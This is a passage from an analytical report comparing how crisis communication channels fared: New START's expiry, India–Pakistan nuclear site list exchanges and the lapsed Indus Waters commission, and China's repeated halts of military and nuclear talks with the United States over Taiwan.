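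Most of New START's own notifications had a different purpose. According to the State Department's 2023 fact sheet, they mainly helped each side verify the other's compliance, especially in combination with inspections. The two governments could stop them without making an accidental war noticeably more likely on any given day. Both kinds of notice were easy to send and required no meeting, so ease alone does not explain which ones lasted. The launch notices lasted partly because they prevented an immediate danger and partly because they rested on a separate agreement, which Russia could leave in place when it suspended New START.

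It is harder to judge whether both governments kept to the limits. Both said they did, but after February 2023 neither could check the other's numbers through the treaty.

### The treaty's expiry and the talks since

New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending both governments' obligation to hold sessions of the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC). The BCC had not met since October 2021, and the session due in spring 2022 was never held.

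Moscow had proposed that both sides keep the treaty's main limits for a time to avoid a new arms race. According to *How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Washington was not interested and said it wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper in August that there was no dialogue between the two governments and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

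Russia still linked strategic talks to its wider relations with the United States after the treaty ended. In June 2026 Ryabkov said he had noticed signals that the United States was interested in discussing some aspects of strategic stability, possibly with Russia alone. But he said a full dialogue would require conditions including a change in American policy towards Russia (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Ryabkov*, 2026).

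On 20 October, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the countries urgently needed to resume talks on strategic stability and nuclear disarmament, according to RIA Novosti's *Peskov* (2026). Ryabkov said the same day that he saw no grounds for resuming them. He said the remaining contact consisted of occasional meetings between senior officials at multilateral events, such as the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and sessions of the UN General Assembly, according to Mironov's *Foreign Ministry Sees No Possibility of Resuming Dialogue* (2026). The statements may be compatible, since Peskov said what should happen and Ryabkov said what he expected.

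In the same remarks, Ryabkov spoke favorably about the prospects for energy cooperation with the United States. By late 2026, Russian officials were ready to do business with Washington while the arms control dialogue stayed frozen. In 1980, by contrast, Carter had cut trade with Moscow but left most arms control work alone.

On 16 November the American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, raised the possibility of a new arms limitation treaty that would include all the nuclear powers, according to RIA Novosti's *US Allows for a New Arms Limitation Treaty* (2026). Such a treaty would be much harder to negotiate than a two-country successor to New START. Until a new treaty exists, the United States and Russia have no joint body in which to ask about each other's strategic weapons.

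## India and Pakistan: nuclear site lists and the Indus commission

The United States and Russia kept warning each other of missile launches after their New START commission had stopped meeting. Similarly, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every 1 January since 1992, whatever happened in the preceding year, but their Permanent Indus Commission, which oversees a 1960 treaty on sharing river water, has not met since May 2022. The commission does not deal with arms control, but it is well known for having outlasted several wars. The same two governments also ran both channels through the same crises.

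### What goes on the list

In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Pakistan began to fear a similar Indian strike on its uranium enrichment plants. According to Mehmood's *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (2024), Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart in 1983 that Pakistan would respond by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. In December 1985 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi and President Zia-ul-Haq publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Their officials turned the promise into a written agreement, which the two countries signed on 31 December 1988.

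The agreement has three articles. In the first, each country agrees not to take or encourage any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. The text, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), defines these as reactors, plants for enrichment, reprocessing or fuel, and any other place that holds nuclear fuel or significant quantities of radioactive material. The second article requires each country to give the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every 1 January, and again whenever there is a change. The third deals with ratification.

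In January 2026, a Pakistani official in Islamabad handed Pakistan's list to an Indian diplomat, and an Indian official in New Delhi handed India's list to a Pakistani diplomat, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The governments announce the exchange but do not publish the lists. On the same day as the 2026 exchange, they also swapped lists of the prisoners they hold from each other's country, according to Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026).

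The coordinates are too rough to aim a missile with. The 1999 lists, the only ones that are public, give degrees and minutes but not seconds, which rounds each location to about two kilometres. For some sensitive sites, the governments gave the coordinates of a nearby town instead. Mehmood calculates that a listed site could lie anywhere within a circle three to six kilometres in radius, an area of up to about 113 square kilometres.

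### What the governments never discuss

During the talks, Pakistan wanted a clause requiring regular contacts about how the agreement was working. India considered it redundant because the two sides would exchange lists every year. In June 1988 Indian negotiators added that Pakistan might use the clause to introduce mutual inspections, which it had long proposed. Pakistan denied this but dropped the clause to finish the draft. The agreement therefore provides for notification through the annual lists, but includes no meetings or procedure for complaints about compliance.

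This left the two countries with nowhere to take complaints. In January 1992, a week after the first exchange of lists, a news agency quoted anonymous Pakistani officials as saying that India had left out important sites. Neither government confirmed the report. Mehmood argues that an omission would not have been a violation, because each country may choose which sites to list. The agreement gives this reading little support, since it defines nuclear installations broadly and does not mention a right to leave any out. American and Soviet commissioners would have argued over such a clause in Geneva, but India and Pakistan have never settled what it means or whether an unlisted site is a legitimate target.

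Early on 28 May 1998, the day of Pakistan's first nuclear tests, its foreign ministry warned the Indian high commissioner about the consequences of any attack on Pakistani nuclear sites. It cited intelligence reports of a planned joint strike by India and Israel. India dismissed the allegation and said it stood by its agreements, including the 1988 agreement. That agreement gave India a specific promise to repeat, but the two governments had to use ordinary diplomatic channels for both the warning and the reply.

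In February 1999 India and Pakistan recognized the need for a consultative body to review all their arms control agreements. They discussed it during a broader dialogue between 2004 and 2008 but never created it. Mehmood regrets that none of their agreements on military conduct has a compliance mechanism, and that they discuss arms control only within wider security talks, which have often broken off.

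### Thirty-five exchanges

India and Pakistan exchanged lists of nuclear installations on 1 January 2026 for the thirty-fifth consecutive time, according to the Indian state broadcaster News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). Counting from 1992, they have not missed a year. They therefore exchanged lists after the Kargil conflict of 1999, during the military standoff of 2001–02, and after the air strikes of February 2019 and the fighting of May 2025.

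The January 2002 exchange of lists was the hardest test, because both armies were mobilized along the border. The Washington Post, which Mehmood cites, reported it under a headline about the standoff easing. In the other three cases, at least five months passed between the end of the fighting and the next exchange. The unbroken record is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because a notification due once a year will usually fall outside the worst weeks of a crisis.

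Mehmood reports the analyst Toby Dalton's view that the exchange is mainly symbolic, since satellites can find nuclear sites and deterrence discourages both countries from attacking them. Mehmood replies that satellites can miss underground or camouflaged sites, and that both militaries presumably load the coordinates into their weapons systems as places not to hit. He has no direct evidence that they do this, and acknowledges that outsiders cannot verify secret war plans. His stronger argument is that when other contacts have stopped, handing over a list shows the other government that the promise still holds, and the public announcement shows people at home that the rivalry has limits.

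### The Indus commission and its wars

The Indus Waters Treaty gave India the use of three eastern rivers, the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej. It gave Pakistan most of the water of the three western rivers, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, which flow through Indian-held territory first. India may build hydropower plants on the western rivers if the plants meet the treaty's limits, including limits on water storage. The World Bank helped negotiate the treaty and still has a role in settling disputes.

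India and Pakistan each appoint a permanent Commissioner for Indus Waters, and the two commissioners make up the commission. They must meet at least once a year, alternately in India and Pakistan, and must also tour sites on the rivers and report to both governments. The governments must exchange river-flow measurements within three months of taking them, according to India's Ministry of Water Resources. According to an arbitration document from the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, Pakistan's entitlements include daily flow data every month, notice of Indian works that would interfere with the western rivers, and a prompt inspection of any site it considers necessary to see.

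Questions about the treaty go first to the commission. If the commissioners cannot agree, a neutral expert can decide certain technical questions and a court of arbitration can rule on disputes, options that the US–Soviet commissions lacked. The commission therefore matters less to a government that expects to win before the expert or the court.

Hindustan Times' *Pact born out of Partition* (2026) describes the treaty as having survived wars and long periods of hostility, and arbitrators noted in 2026 that it had remained in force through several armed conflicts. This is better evidence about the treaty than about the commission's meetings. The commission had to meet only once a year, and the wars of 1965 and 1971 and the Kargil conflict each lasted less than three months, so it could have kept to its schedule without meeting during any of them.

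Sometime after 2011, India's water ministry counted 110 meetings and 117 tours by the Indus commission since 1960. The commissioners therefore met about twice a year on average, about twice as often as the treaty required, over a period that included all three conflicts. An average can hide a gap, but they clearly did not abandon the commission after any of these conflicts.

### From a postponed meeting to abeyance

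India began to use the commission for protest in 2016. After militants attacked an Indian army base at Uri that September, India postponed the commission's meetings, saying they required an atmosphere free of terror. The commissioners met again the following March. The commission has to meet only once a year, so India had ample time to delay meetings in protest, and it did so without leaving the treaty.

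In 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, India threatened to cut off Pakistan's water. Officials later clarified that restricting Pakistan's supply would violate the Indus Waters Treaty, according to the exam-preparation site Drishti IAS.

The current break began before the attack that India cites as its reason. At a seminar in June 2026, Pakistan's Indus commissioner, Syed Muhammad Mehar Ali Shah, said that the commission had last met in May 2022 and that monthly data had been outstanding since August 2023. He also said that India had left several important messages unanswered (Peoples' Review, *Escalating Indo-Pakistan water dispute*, 2026). By his account, the commission had not met for almost three years when India announced its formal decision in April 2025.

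Shah was speaking for one side, but the dates suggest a dispute over the treaty itself. Pakistan objected to the design of two Indian hydropower projects, Kishenganga and Ratle. In 2022 the World Bank let two procedures go ahead, appointing a neutral expert and the chairman of a court of arbitration, but warned that running both at once raised practical and legal problems. India argued that the expert and the court could not both consider the same issue and refused to recognize the court, according to Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026). India also wanted to renegotiate the treaty. Either dispute could explain why India lost interest in the commission.

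On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called for a neutral investigation. The next day, India's cabinet security committee put the Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for cross-border terrorism". This linkage sets a very demanding condition, because Pakistan's Indus commissioner cannot satisfy it through any action on the rivers and India alone decides whether Pakistan has met it.

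Shah said that Pakistan kept sending its own data and asking for meetings and inspections. He had also written to his Indian counterpart four times about sudden changes in the flow of the Chenab and received no reply. He complained that a downstream country without data has to guess whether such changes come from the weather or from someone operating a dam, but he was careful not to claim that India had caused them. The commission was supposed to discuss ambiguous events of this kind.

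### The court that India ignores

Pakistan turned to the arbitrators. India stayed away from their proceedings, including a three-day hearing in April 2026 on the treaty's status, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026). The arbitrators therefore had to establish India's views from other sources. For an award in August 2025, these included the commission's records, according to a Permanent Court of Arbitration press release, even though the commission had last met three years earlier.

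On 31 August 2026 the court ruled unanimously that the abeyance had no legal effect. According to ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026), the court found that the treaty allows neither party to suspend it alone. The arbitrators took India's allegation of terrorism seriously but held that, even if true, it would not be a material breach of a treaty that deals only with water. They also decided that the abeyance could not be a lawful countermeasure, partly because it would disable the treaty's means of settling disputes. Washington had justified withholding New START data as a countermeasure.

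The court also barred India from pouring concrete above certain levels on parts of the Ratle dam until 90 days after the neutral expert rules on the dam's design. The expert's decision is due in July 2027, as Ahmed and Saaliq (2026) reported in *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan*. India rejected the whole ruling, saying the court was illegally constituted.

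The ruling has not revived the commission. On 20 November, shortly before Pakistan's climate minister, Musadik Masood Malik, was due to attend a regional forum in New Delhi, India repeated that the treaty was still in abeyance (Bishnu J, *India says no change in Indus Waters Treaty position*, 2026). Two days later, Malik told reporters there that nobody had invited him to bilateral talks and asked, "Without a mechanism, how can we discuss bilateral issues?" (IANS, *Pak Minister deflects questions on his Indus Waters Treaty remarks*, 2026). He said he would discuss the treaty if India asked (The New Indian Express, *Pak minister seeks India's invitation for talks on Indus Waters Treaty*, 2026). A Pakistani minister could visit the Indian capital while the two water commissioners were not exchanging letters. The commission's next yearly meeting is now more than three years overdue.

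### Why the lists lasted and the commission did not

The simplest explanation is that the lists are exchanged on a fixed date, while the commission has to arrange meetings. The two governments don't have to agree on a place for the exchange or send delegations, because diplomats already posted to the two capitals can do it. The exchange has no agenda, so neither side can use it to complain. If one government failed to hand over its list on 1 January, the other would know that day, whereas a commission can lapse because one commissioner doesn't answer a letter.

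A fixed schedule makes an exchange easy to continue, but it doesn't give a government a reason to continue it. The Indus Waters Treaty required India to send river data regularly, without waiting for a meeting, but by Pakistan's account India stopped in 2023. Russia also ended its New START notifications that year.

India continues to exchange nuclear site lists because it needs the same protection as Pakistan. Each country has reactors and nuclear fuel within the other's reach, and they exchange the lists simultaneously. The prisoner lists are similarly balanced because each country holds some of the other's citizens. On the Indus, India controls the upstream stretches of the western rivers, and Pakistan needs to know what India is doing there. India gets much less from the commission, where Pakistan can object to its dams. Pakistan's decision to keep sending data gave India no reason to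 resume, because India did not depend on that data.

This inequality cannot be the whole explanation, since the rivers ran the same way during the six decades when the commission met. India's view of the treaty had also changed. Its officials now argued that population growth, energy needs and better dam technology justified new terms, and Pakistan had not agreed to a renegotiation on the lines India wanted. In 1980 the Soviet Union and the United States both still wanted the limits that their commission dealt with. By 2025 India no longer wanted the Indus treaty in its existing form, so it lost little by halting the commission and may have strengthened its case for a new treaty.

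A halt also gives India far more leverage over water than it would over nuclear sites. Pakistan depends on the rivers for its crops, so it worries when India withholds flow data. Withholding the nuclear list would give India nothing to bargain with, because most of the sites on last year's list have not moved and Pakistan would lose very little information. It could also frighten Pakistan by looking like preparation for an attack, and Pakistan could withhold its own list in return.

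The leverage has not yet produced the result India demanded. Nearly nineteen months after its decision, India had not changed its position, which implies that it thought Pakistan had not met the condition. Meanwhile Pakistan had obtained a favourable ruling and taken its case to the UN Security Council. Uttam Kumar Sinha, an Indian analyst quoted by Business Standard, thought this campaign was winning Pakistan sympathy abroad, which had political advantages. India may still consider the halt worthwhile as a punishment, or as a way to get a different treaty, even if it never changes Pakistani policy on militants.

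The narrow scope of the 1988 agreement has also helped it last. In 1994 and 1998 India proposed extending it to cities and economic targets. Pakistan, whose main cities lie near the border and whose conventional forces are weaker, did not want to give up the threat of nuclear retaliation against such targets. In 1994 it asked India to pull back troops and long-range weapons in return, but India did not respond favourably. Both times, the governments left the agreement unchanged.

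Mehmood wants to add a consultative commission to take up the questions the lists leave open. He thinks the two governments are more likely to accept it as a separate measure than as an amendment, because renegotiating the original agreement could put it at risk. Separation would also allow the diplomats in Islamabad and New Delhi to keep handing over their lists on 1 January if a later government boycotted the new commission over a terrorist attack.

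## US–China military and nuclear talks, halted over Taiwan

China has halted military talks with the United States over issues outside the negotiators' control, usually American arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims as its territory. India similarly cited militant attacks, which the two water commissioners could do nothing about, when it put the Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance. China cut back military contacts in 2007, 2008, 2010, 2011 and 2022, and put nuclear consultations on hold in 2024. These halts are the closest precedent for the AI dialogue and incident channel because it is between the same two governments.

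### An agreement to hold meetings

The U.S. and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea and in the air under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. The U.S. Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense signed it in Beijing on 19 January 1998 as the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*. It provides for an annual meeting of two to three days, which the countries take turns hosting. An admiral or general leads each delegation, which also includes civilian officials. Working groups of specialists study topics chosen at the annual meeting and report back to it. The two sides can also hold special meetings on a specific concern. Delegates keep the details private and release only a summary that both sides have approved.

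The maritime agreement makes meetings easy to avoid. Both sides must agree on the agenda and on holding any special meeting, whereas either side alone could call a session of the US–Soviet commission or the New START commission. Under Article V, a side that "cannot participate" only has to notify the other in writing. The drafters may have been thinking of budgets, since the article opens by making participation subject to available funds, but it doesn't limit the acceptable reasons. A government can therefore stay away for years without giving the three months' written notice needed to leave the agreement.

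The agreement also contained no rules for ships or aircraft, unlike the US–Soviet naval agreement of 1972, and did not cover communication during a crisis. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2014), a history written for the US Congress, describes it as an agreement "to talk about talking". Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official, said that the Americans had avoided the name of the 1972 agreement because of its Cold War connotations. The two militaries' annual meeting became a compliance channel in the full sense only after they adopted a separate memorandum on safe behaviour in late 2014. At the meeting, they now review how each side has carried out the memorandum.

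Even without a political crisis, the meetings were irregular and often unproductive. The two sides took eight years to hold their first joint exercise under the agreement, a search and rescue drill in 2006. At a meeting in Honolulu in October 2010, the Americans raised several cases of Chinese ships and aircraft endangering American crews. The Chinese delegates repeated their complaints about American reconnaissance. According to Kan, they rejected the possibility of an accident because they held that any collision would be the fault of the country whose ships and planes had come so close to China.

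Kurt Campbell, a former US assistant secretary of state, argued in 2014 that the United States wanted such talks to prevent crises, while China wanted them to reduce American operations near its coast. He also thought that China deterred opponents by keeping them uncertain, and that closer contact between the two militaries would weaken that deterrence. If Campbell was right, Beijing gives up little by missing a maritime meeting. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command has since said that the talks are "not designed to resolve areas of disagreement" but to manage risk and make encounters safer.

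### Six halts since 2001

The maritime meetings are one of several military channels. The Defense Consultative Talks, which began in 1997, bring together senior defence officials. The Defense Policy Coordination Talks, which began in 2006, take place at a lower level. The table shows the main halts and the time from each halt to the first known comparable meeting.

| Start | Trigger | What stopped | Months to restart |
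|---|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | Collision of a Chinese fighter and a US reconnaissance plane | US ship and aircraft visits and social contacts; other exchanges only case by case | 12 to the annual maritime meeting; 18–20 to the Defense Consultative Talks |
| October 2007 | US arms sales to Taiwan | Annual maritime meeting; US Navy visits to Hong Kong | About 4 |
| October 2008 | US arms sales to Taiwan | Some military exchanges; nonproliferation talks | About 5 |
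| January 2010 | US arms sales to Taiwan | Some military exchanges; security and arms control meetings of deputy ministers | 8–9 to a maritime meeting; almost 12 to a visit by the US defence secretary |
| September 2011 | US arms sales to Taiwan | Visit by the US Pacific commander; an army band's tour; two joint exercises | Under 3 to the Defense Consultative Talks, which may never have stopped |
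| August 2022 | House speaker's visit to Taiwan | Talks between regional commanders; Defense Policy Coordination Talks; maritime meetings | 17 to the policy talks; 20 to a maritime working group; 25 to the commanders' call |

The United States imposed the restrictions of 2001. On 1 April a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 over the South China Sea. The EP-3 landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the Chinese military held its 24 crew members for 11 days. A Pentagon memo of 30 April outlined a suspension of contacts with the Chinese military. The White House objected, so the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, approved contacts case by case instead. He said "it really wasn't business as usual". The United States had also suspended military contacts in 1989, after the Chinese government killed demonstrators around Tiananmen Square.

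Unlike the later disputes over Taiwan, the collision was the kind of event that the maritime agreement covered. The Office of International Information Programs (2002), a US government agency, described a three-day meeting in April 2002 as only the third annual meeting since the agreement was signed in January 1998. Because the two sides had not been meeting every year, the year after the collision does not stand out as a gap.

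The clearest case of a missed meeting came in 2007, when China refused to attend the annual maritime meeting planned for October after the Bush administration notified Congress of arms sales to Taiwan. In November, China turned away an American carrier group and two minesweepers in distress from Hong Kong. But it was choosing which contacts to cut, since that same month it received the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, and agreed in principle to a defence hotline. The maritime channel was already in trouble before the arms sales, since no working group met in 2007.

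China's next three halts were partial too. In January 2010 President Barack Obama notified Congress of five arms sales to Taiwan, and Beijing announced the next day that it would postpone some military exchanges. But in February it let the carrier Nimitz visit Hong Kong, and the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said he knew of no activity already under way that China had called off. In June the Chinese military declined to host Gates, the US defence secretary, and Chinese officials blamed the arms sales. Kan suggests that the timing may also have been awkward for Beijing, because South Korea had just announced that North Korea, which China supported, had sunk a South Korean warship.

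China has also stopped military contacts over issues other than Taiwan. In September 2018 Beijing postponed talks between the two countries' joint staffs after Washington imposed sanctions on the Chinese military's procurement department for buying Russian weapons.

### The eight measures of August 2022

US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in early August 2022. On 5 August, China's foreign ministry listed eight responses in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). China cancelled a "Theater Commanders Talk", the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the maritime meetings. It suspended climate talks and cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime and counternarcotics.

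The ministry cancelled the military talks but only suspended the civilian cooperation. The Chinese text suggests that it was cancelling particular meetings rather than ending the military channels for good. In a translation by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan*, the first item is the cancellation of a phone call between the commanders, and the next two are also cancellations of meetings. The ministry did not say that China was withdrawing from the 1998 agreement, but it gave no date or condition for resuming anything on the list.

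The measures went well beyond the earlier halts, which had mainly affected military exchanges and weapons talks. Several covered issues on which Washington wanted China's help, such as drug trafficking. None of the officials working on these issues could have stopped Pelosi from travelling.

In 2022 Beijing cancelled the technical maritime meetings and the political talks in the same announcement, even though the two had been kept separate. American and Chinese officials had held a special dialogue in 2005 to discuss policy disputes and end an impasse in the maritime talks, and this dialogue became the Defense Policy Coordination Talks. In 2008 the American delegates opposed Chinese proposals to bring policy differences back into the maritime meetings. The US–Soviet commission had similarly kept to technical matters.

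Some contacts survived. Beijing's list of eight measures did not mention the defence hotline, military attachés or meetings between ministers. In November 2022 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Bali, and the two governments resumed their climate talks after a break of about three months. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, met his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia a week later. But the three cancelled military channels remained closed. Beijing was evidently willing to lift some of its measures while keeping others in place.

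### The call that Beijing declined

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Washington said it was for surveillance, and Beijing said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. The Pentagon said it had asked for a secure call between Austin and Wei immediately after the shootdown and that China had declined. China's defence ministry replied that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation because it had used force against a civilian airship.

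American officials had faced this problem before. In December 1997 a Chinese naval officer asked Admiral Joseph Prueher, the US commander in the Pacific, what he had been thinking during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. Prueher answered, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number." By April 2001 he was the US ambassador in Beijing and had the numbers, but immediately after the EP-3 collision neither the foreign ministry nor the military would answer or return his calls.

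American officials formally proposed the hotline in February 2004, and the two sides signed an agreement four years later. In its first operational use, in May 2008, an American admiral and a Chinese general discussed earthquake relief deliveries. When Chinese ships harassed American surveillance ships in March 2009, Gates did not use it. According to Kan, the Chinese military did not agree to put the line into actual use until May 2011. The Obama administration then used it for routine conversations as well as crises, which at least gave officials on both sides some practice.

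In 2023 the ministers had the equipment to talk, but a call requires both to take part, so Beijing could refuse it as a protest, just as it could refuse a meeting. The United States and Russia still exchange advance notices of missile launches, which are less vulnerable to such refusals because the recipient doesn't have to reply. Beijing's refusal of the call did not cause an accident, since the balloon was already in the sea, but it showed that Beijing was willing, at a tense moment, to leave the American defence secretary unable to speak directly with its defence minister.

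At a meeting near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to resume senior military communication, the policy talks, the maritime meetings and calls between regional commanders. The countries' top military officers spoke by video in December. The policy talks followed in January 2024 and a maritime working group met in April, but the regional commanders did not hold their call until September, ten months after the presidents' agreement.

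Washington had not met Beijing's usual demand on Taiwan. It approved another $300 million in military equipment and services for the island in December 2023, a month after the summit, but the policy talks still went ahead in January. Beijing seems to have needed a successful meeting between the leaders to reopen the channels. In a similar case, the Chinese military asked in September 2010 to resume all exchanges, and Gates made his postponed visit the following January, days before President Hu Jintao travelled to Washington.

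### One round of nuclear consultations

US administrations had been seeking nuclear talks with China since the 1990s. In 1998 President Bill Clinton announced that the two countries would not target strategic nuclear weapons at each other, but nothing was done to implement the statement. In 2006 President George W. Bush and Chinese President Hu Jintao discussed a visit to the United States by General Jing Zhiyuan, the commander of China's nuclear missile force, but Jing declined to set a date. Experts from the two militaries held one round of talks on nuclear strategy in April 2008. Two years later, the Pentagon reported that China had not agreed to another.

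On 6 November 2023, nine days before the presidents met, US and Chinese officials held talks in Washington on arms control and nonproliferation. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, led the American side, and Sun Xiaobo, the director-general for arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, led the Chinese side. They issued no joint statement.

No second round took place. By July 2024 American officials were telling reporters that China had declined to hold one. Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed this on 17 July and blamed continued US arms sales to Taiwan. According to *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024), Washington had announced four sales since the November meeting, together worth just over $1 billion. They consisted of military electronics and support services, spare parts for F-16 fighters, and drones, including loitering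 munitions, which circle above a target before striking it. In April Congress had also provided $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan, which could be used for loans and loan guarantees.

Gregory Kulacki (2024), an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US* that Beijing had other reasons as well. He notes that Lin also complained of other American actions that damaged trust, which Kulacki takes to include tariffs, limits on China's access to technology, and greater American military activity around China. The November meeting had also disappointed both sides. The Americans had hoped to learn about China's nuclear plans, but a senior official complained that they had learned nothing new. The Chinese apparently saw no sign that Washington would stop treating China as a strategic competitor.

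Kulacki also cites an unofficial meeting of experts in Shanghai four months later. Hu Side, a former head of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, led the Chinese group. Its members assured the Americans that China would never use nuclear weapons first, even in a war over Taiwan, and that it was not trying to match the number of American weapons. The Chinese group reacted badly to the American message. One longtime participant said he had "lost heart", although others were less pessimistic. Participants' views went to senior officials in Beijing, and Kulacki thinks they very likely influenced the decision to stop the official talks.

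He doesn't have direct evidence for this last step, but the timing supports his broader argument. Despite the 2024 arms sales, Beijing continued the maritime meetings and the policy talks, which it had only just resumed. The regional commanders held their first call less than two months after Lin's announcement. If arms sales alone had led Beijing to cut the nuclear talks, it would have had as much reason to cut these channels.

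China's long reluctance to discuss its nuclear forces suggests a simpler reason for leaving the talks than the ones Kulacki stresses. Chinese officers have seen uncertainty about their much smaller arsenal as part of what deters an attack, so agreeing to American requests for openness would have meant giving up some of that deterrence. Taiwan may have been both a sincere grievance and a convenient reason to leave talks that Beijing had never much wanted. No agreement required a second round of consultations, so leaving was easy.

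### Beijing's case for linkage

Chinese officials openly defend tying cooperation on one issue to the state of the wider relationship. In September 2021 John Kerry, the US climate envoy, asked China to treat climate change separately from other disputes. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, replied that the Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis, but an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later turn to desert too. In August 2022 China suspended the climate talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

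Lin made the same argument more formally in 2024. He said American arms sales and other actions had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the consultations, according to Asia News Network's *Beijing suspends arms control consultations with US* (2024). He said China was still willing to discuss arms control on the basis of mutual respect, but the United States had to respect China's core interests and "create necessary conditions" for dialogue.

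This view predates the present disputes. A 1999 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, which Kan summarizes, found that the Americans began with lower-level exchanges, hoping these would lead to understanding and eventually to strategic agreement, while the Chinese wanted strategic agreement before specific activities. The Chinese saw the military relationship as political, not as a set of professional exchanges that could stand by itself. In 2011 Chen Zhou, a Chinese military researcher, said that China's military considered trust a condition of openness, whereas Western militaries thought openness had to come first.

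The Biden administration rejected this reasoning. It favoured "compartmentalization", or separating nuclear matters from other disputes, according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). A State Department spokesman said China was following "Russia's lead" in refusing to discuss arms control while other problems remained. The comparison with Moscow's position on New START was fair, but Beijing's habit of halting talks is much older and also resembles the linkage that Nixon adopted in 1969.

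American officials have not always insisted on separating military contacts from the overall relationship either. In January 2011, Michael Schiffer of the Pentagon said that neither side should use these contacts as a reward or a punishment, but also that neither should view them as separate from the overall relationship. Chinese officials could have used the second statement to describe their own policy.

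Beijing's argument is most persuasive for talks in which one side has to reveal secrets, because a government that expects the other to use its disclosures against it has good reason to want some trust first. The argument is much weaker for maritime safety, since two crews can collide regardless of relations between their governments. Beijing's condition is also vague: Lin did not say which sales would have to stop or how Washington could show that it had created a suitable atmosphere, so only Beijing could decide when the talks might resume. India's condition for restoring the Indus treaty has the same problem.

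### Whether the halts changed American policy

The halts did not stop American arms sales to Taiwan. The Bush administration notified Congress of more sales in October 2008, eight months after the maritime meetings resumed. The Obama administration did the same in 2010 and 2011, and the Biden administration announced two sales in June 2024, while China was refusing a second round of nuclear talks. American reconnaissance flights near China, which Beijing had also long objected to, continued as well.

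A few events could look like concessions to Beijing. Obama notified Congress of no major arms sales to Taiwan in 2009, the year he first visited Beijing as president, but he sent five notifications on a single day in January 2010. Also in 2009, Congress broadened the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power to cover cooperation as well. Beijing had listed the report among the obstacles to military contacts. Kan does not attribute either event to the 2008 halt. In 2023, Pelosi's successor as speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California instead of flying to Taipei. Fear that China would repeat the large military exercises it held around Taiwan in August 2022, after Pelosi's visit, is a more likely reason than the loss of the military talks.

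Kan judges the suspensions counterproductive because they raised tension between the two countries. They also affected the US Navy most, the service that most favoured contact with China. Beijing punished the United States for selling the weapons but did not retaliate against Taiwan for buying them.

These critics assume that Beijing expected the halts to change American policy. Campbell argued in 2005 that the Chinese military also used halts to send messages or to retaliate for perceived wrongs. A halt can succeed as a protest even if the next arms sale goes ahead, and China loses little if its officers don't value the meetings. Some American critics of the contacts thought instead that Washington had given Beijing leverage by showing how much it wanted to meet.

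### Talks and arms sales in 2026

The maritime talks were running normally in 2026. A working group met in Hawaii on 28–29 May, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The year's second working group meeting and the annual session took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). Delegates reviewed the past year's conduct under the memorandum on safe behaviour and discussed topics for 2027. According to the Chinese statement, the meeting aimed to carry out the consensus of the two heads of state, which fits Beijing's view that such talks depend on agreement between the leaders.

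American arms sales to Taiwan had continued. President Donald Trump approved $11 billion in arms for Taiwan in December 2025, according to CNA's *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election* (2026). That was about ten times the value of the four sales that preceded the 2024 halt in nuclear talks. If Beijing stopped any maritime meetings in response, it had resumed them by May.

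A second package, worth about $14 billion, has stalled. In August Michael McCaul, a senior House Republican, said he expected Trump to send it to Congress soon and that relations with Beijing would not affect arms sales (Focus Taiwan, *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress*, 2026). A White House review was still holding it up in September. That month, in *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026), Andrew Harding, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, recalled Trump's remark that arms sales to Taiwan could be "a very good negotiating chip" with China and urged him not to use them that way.

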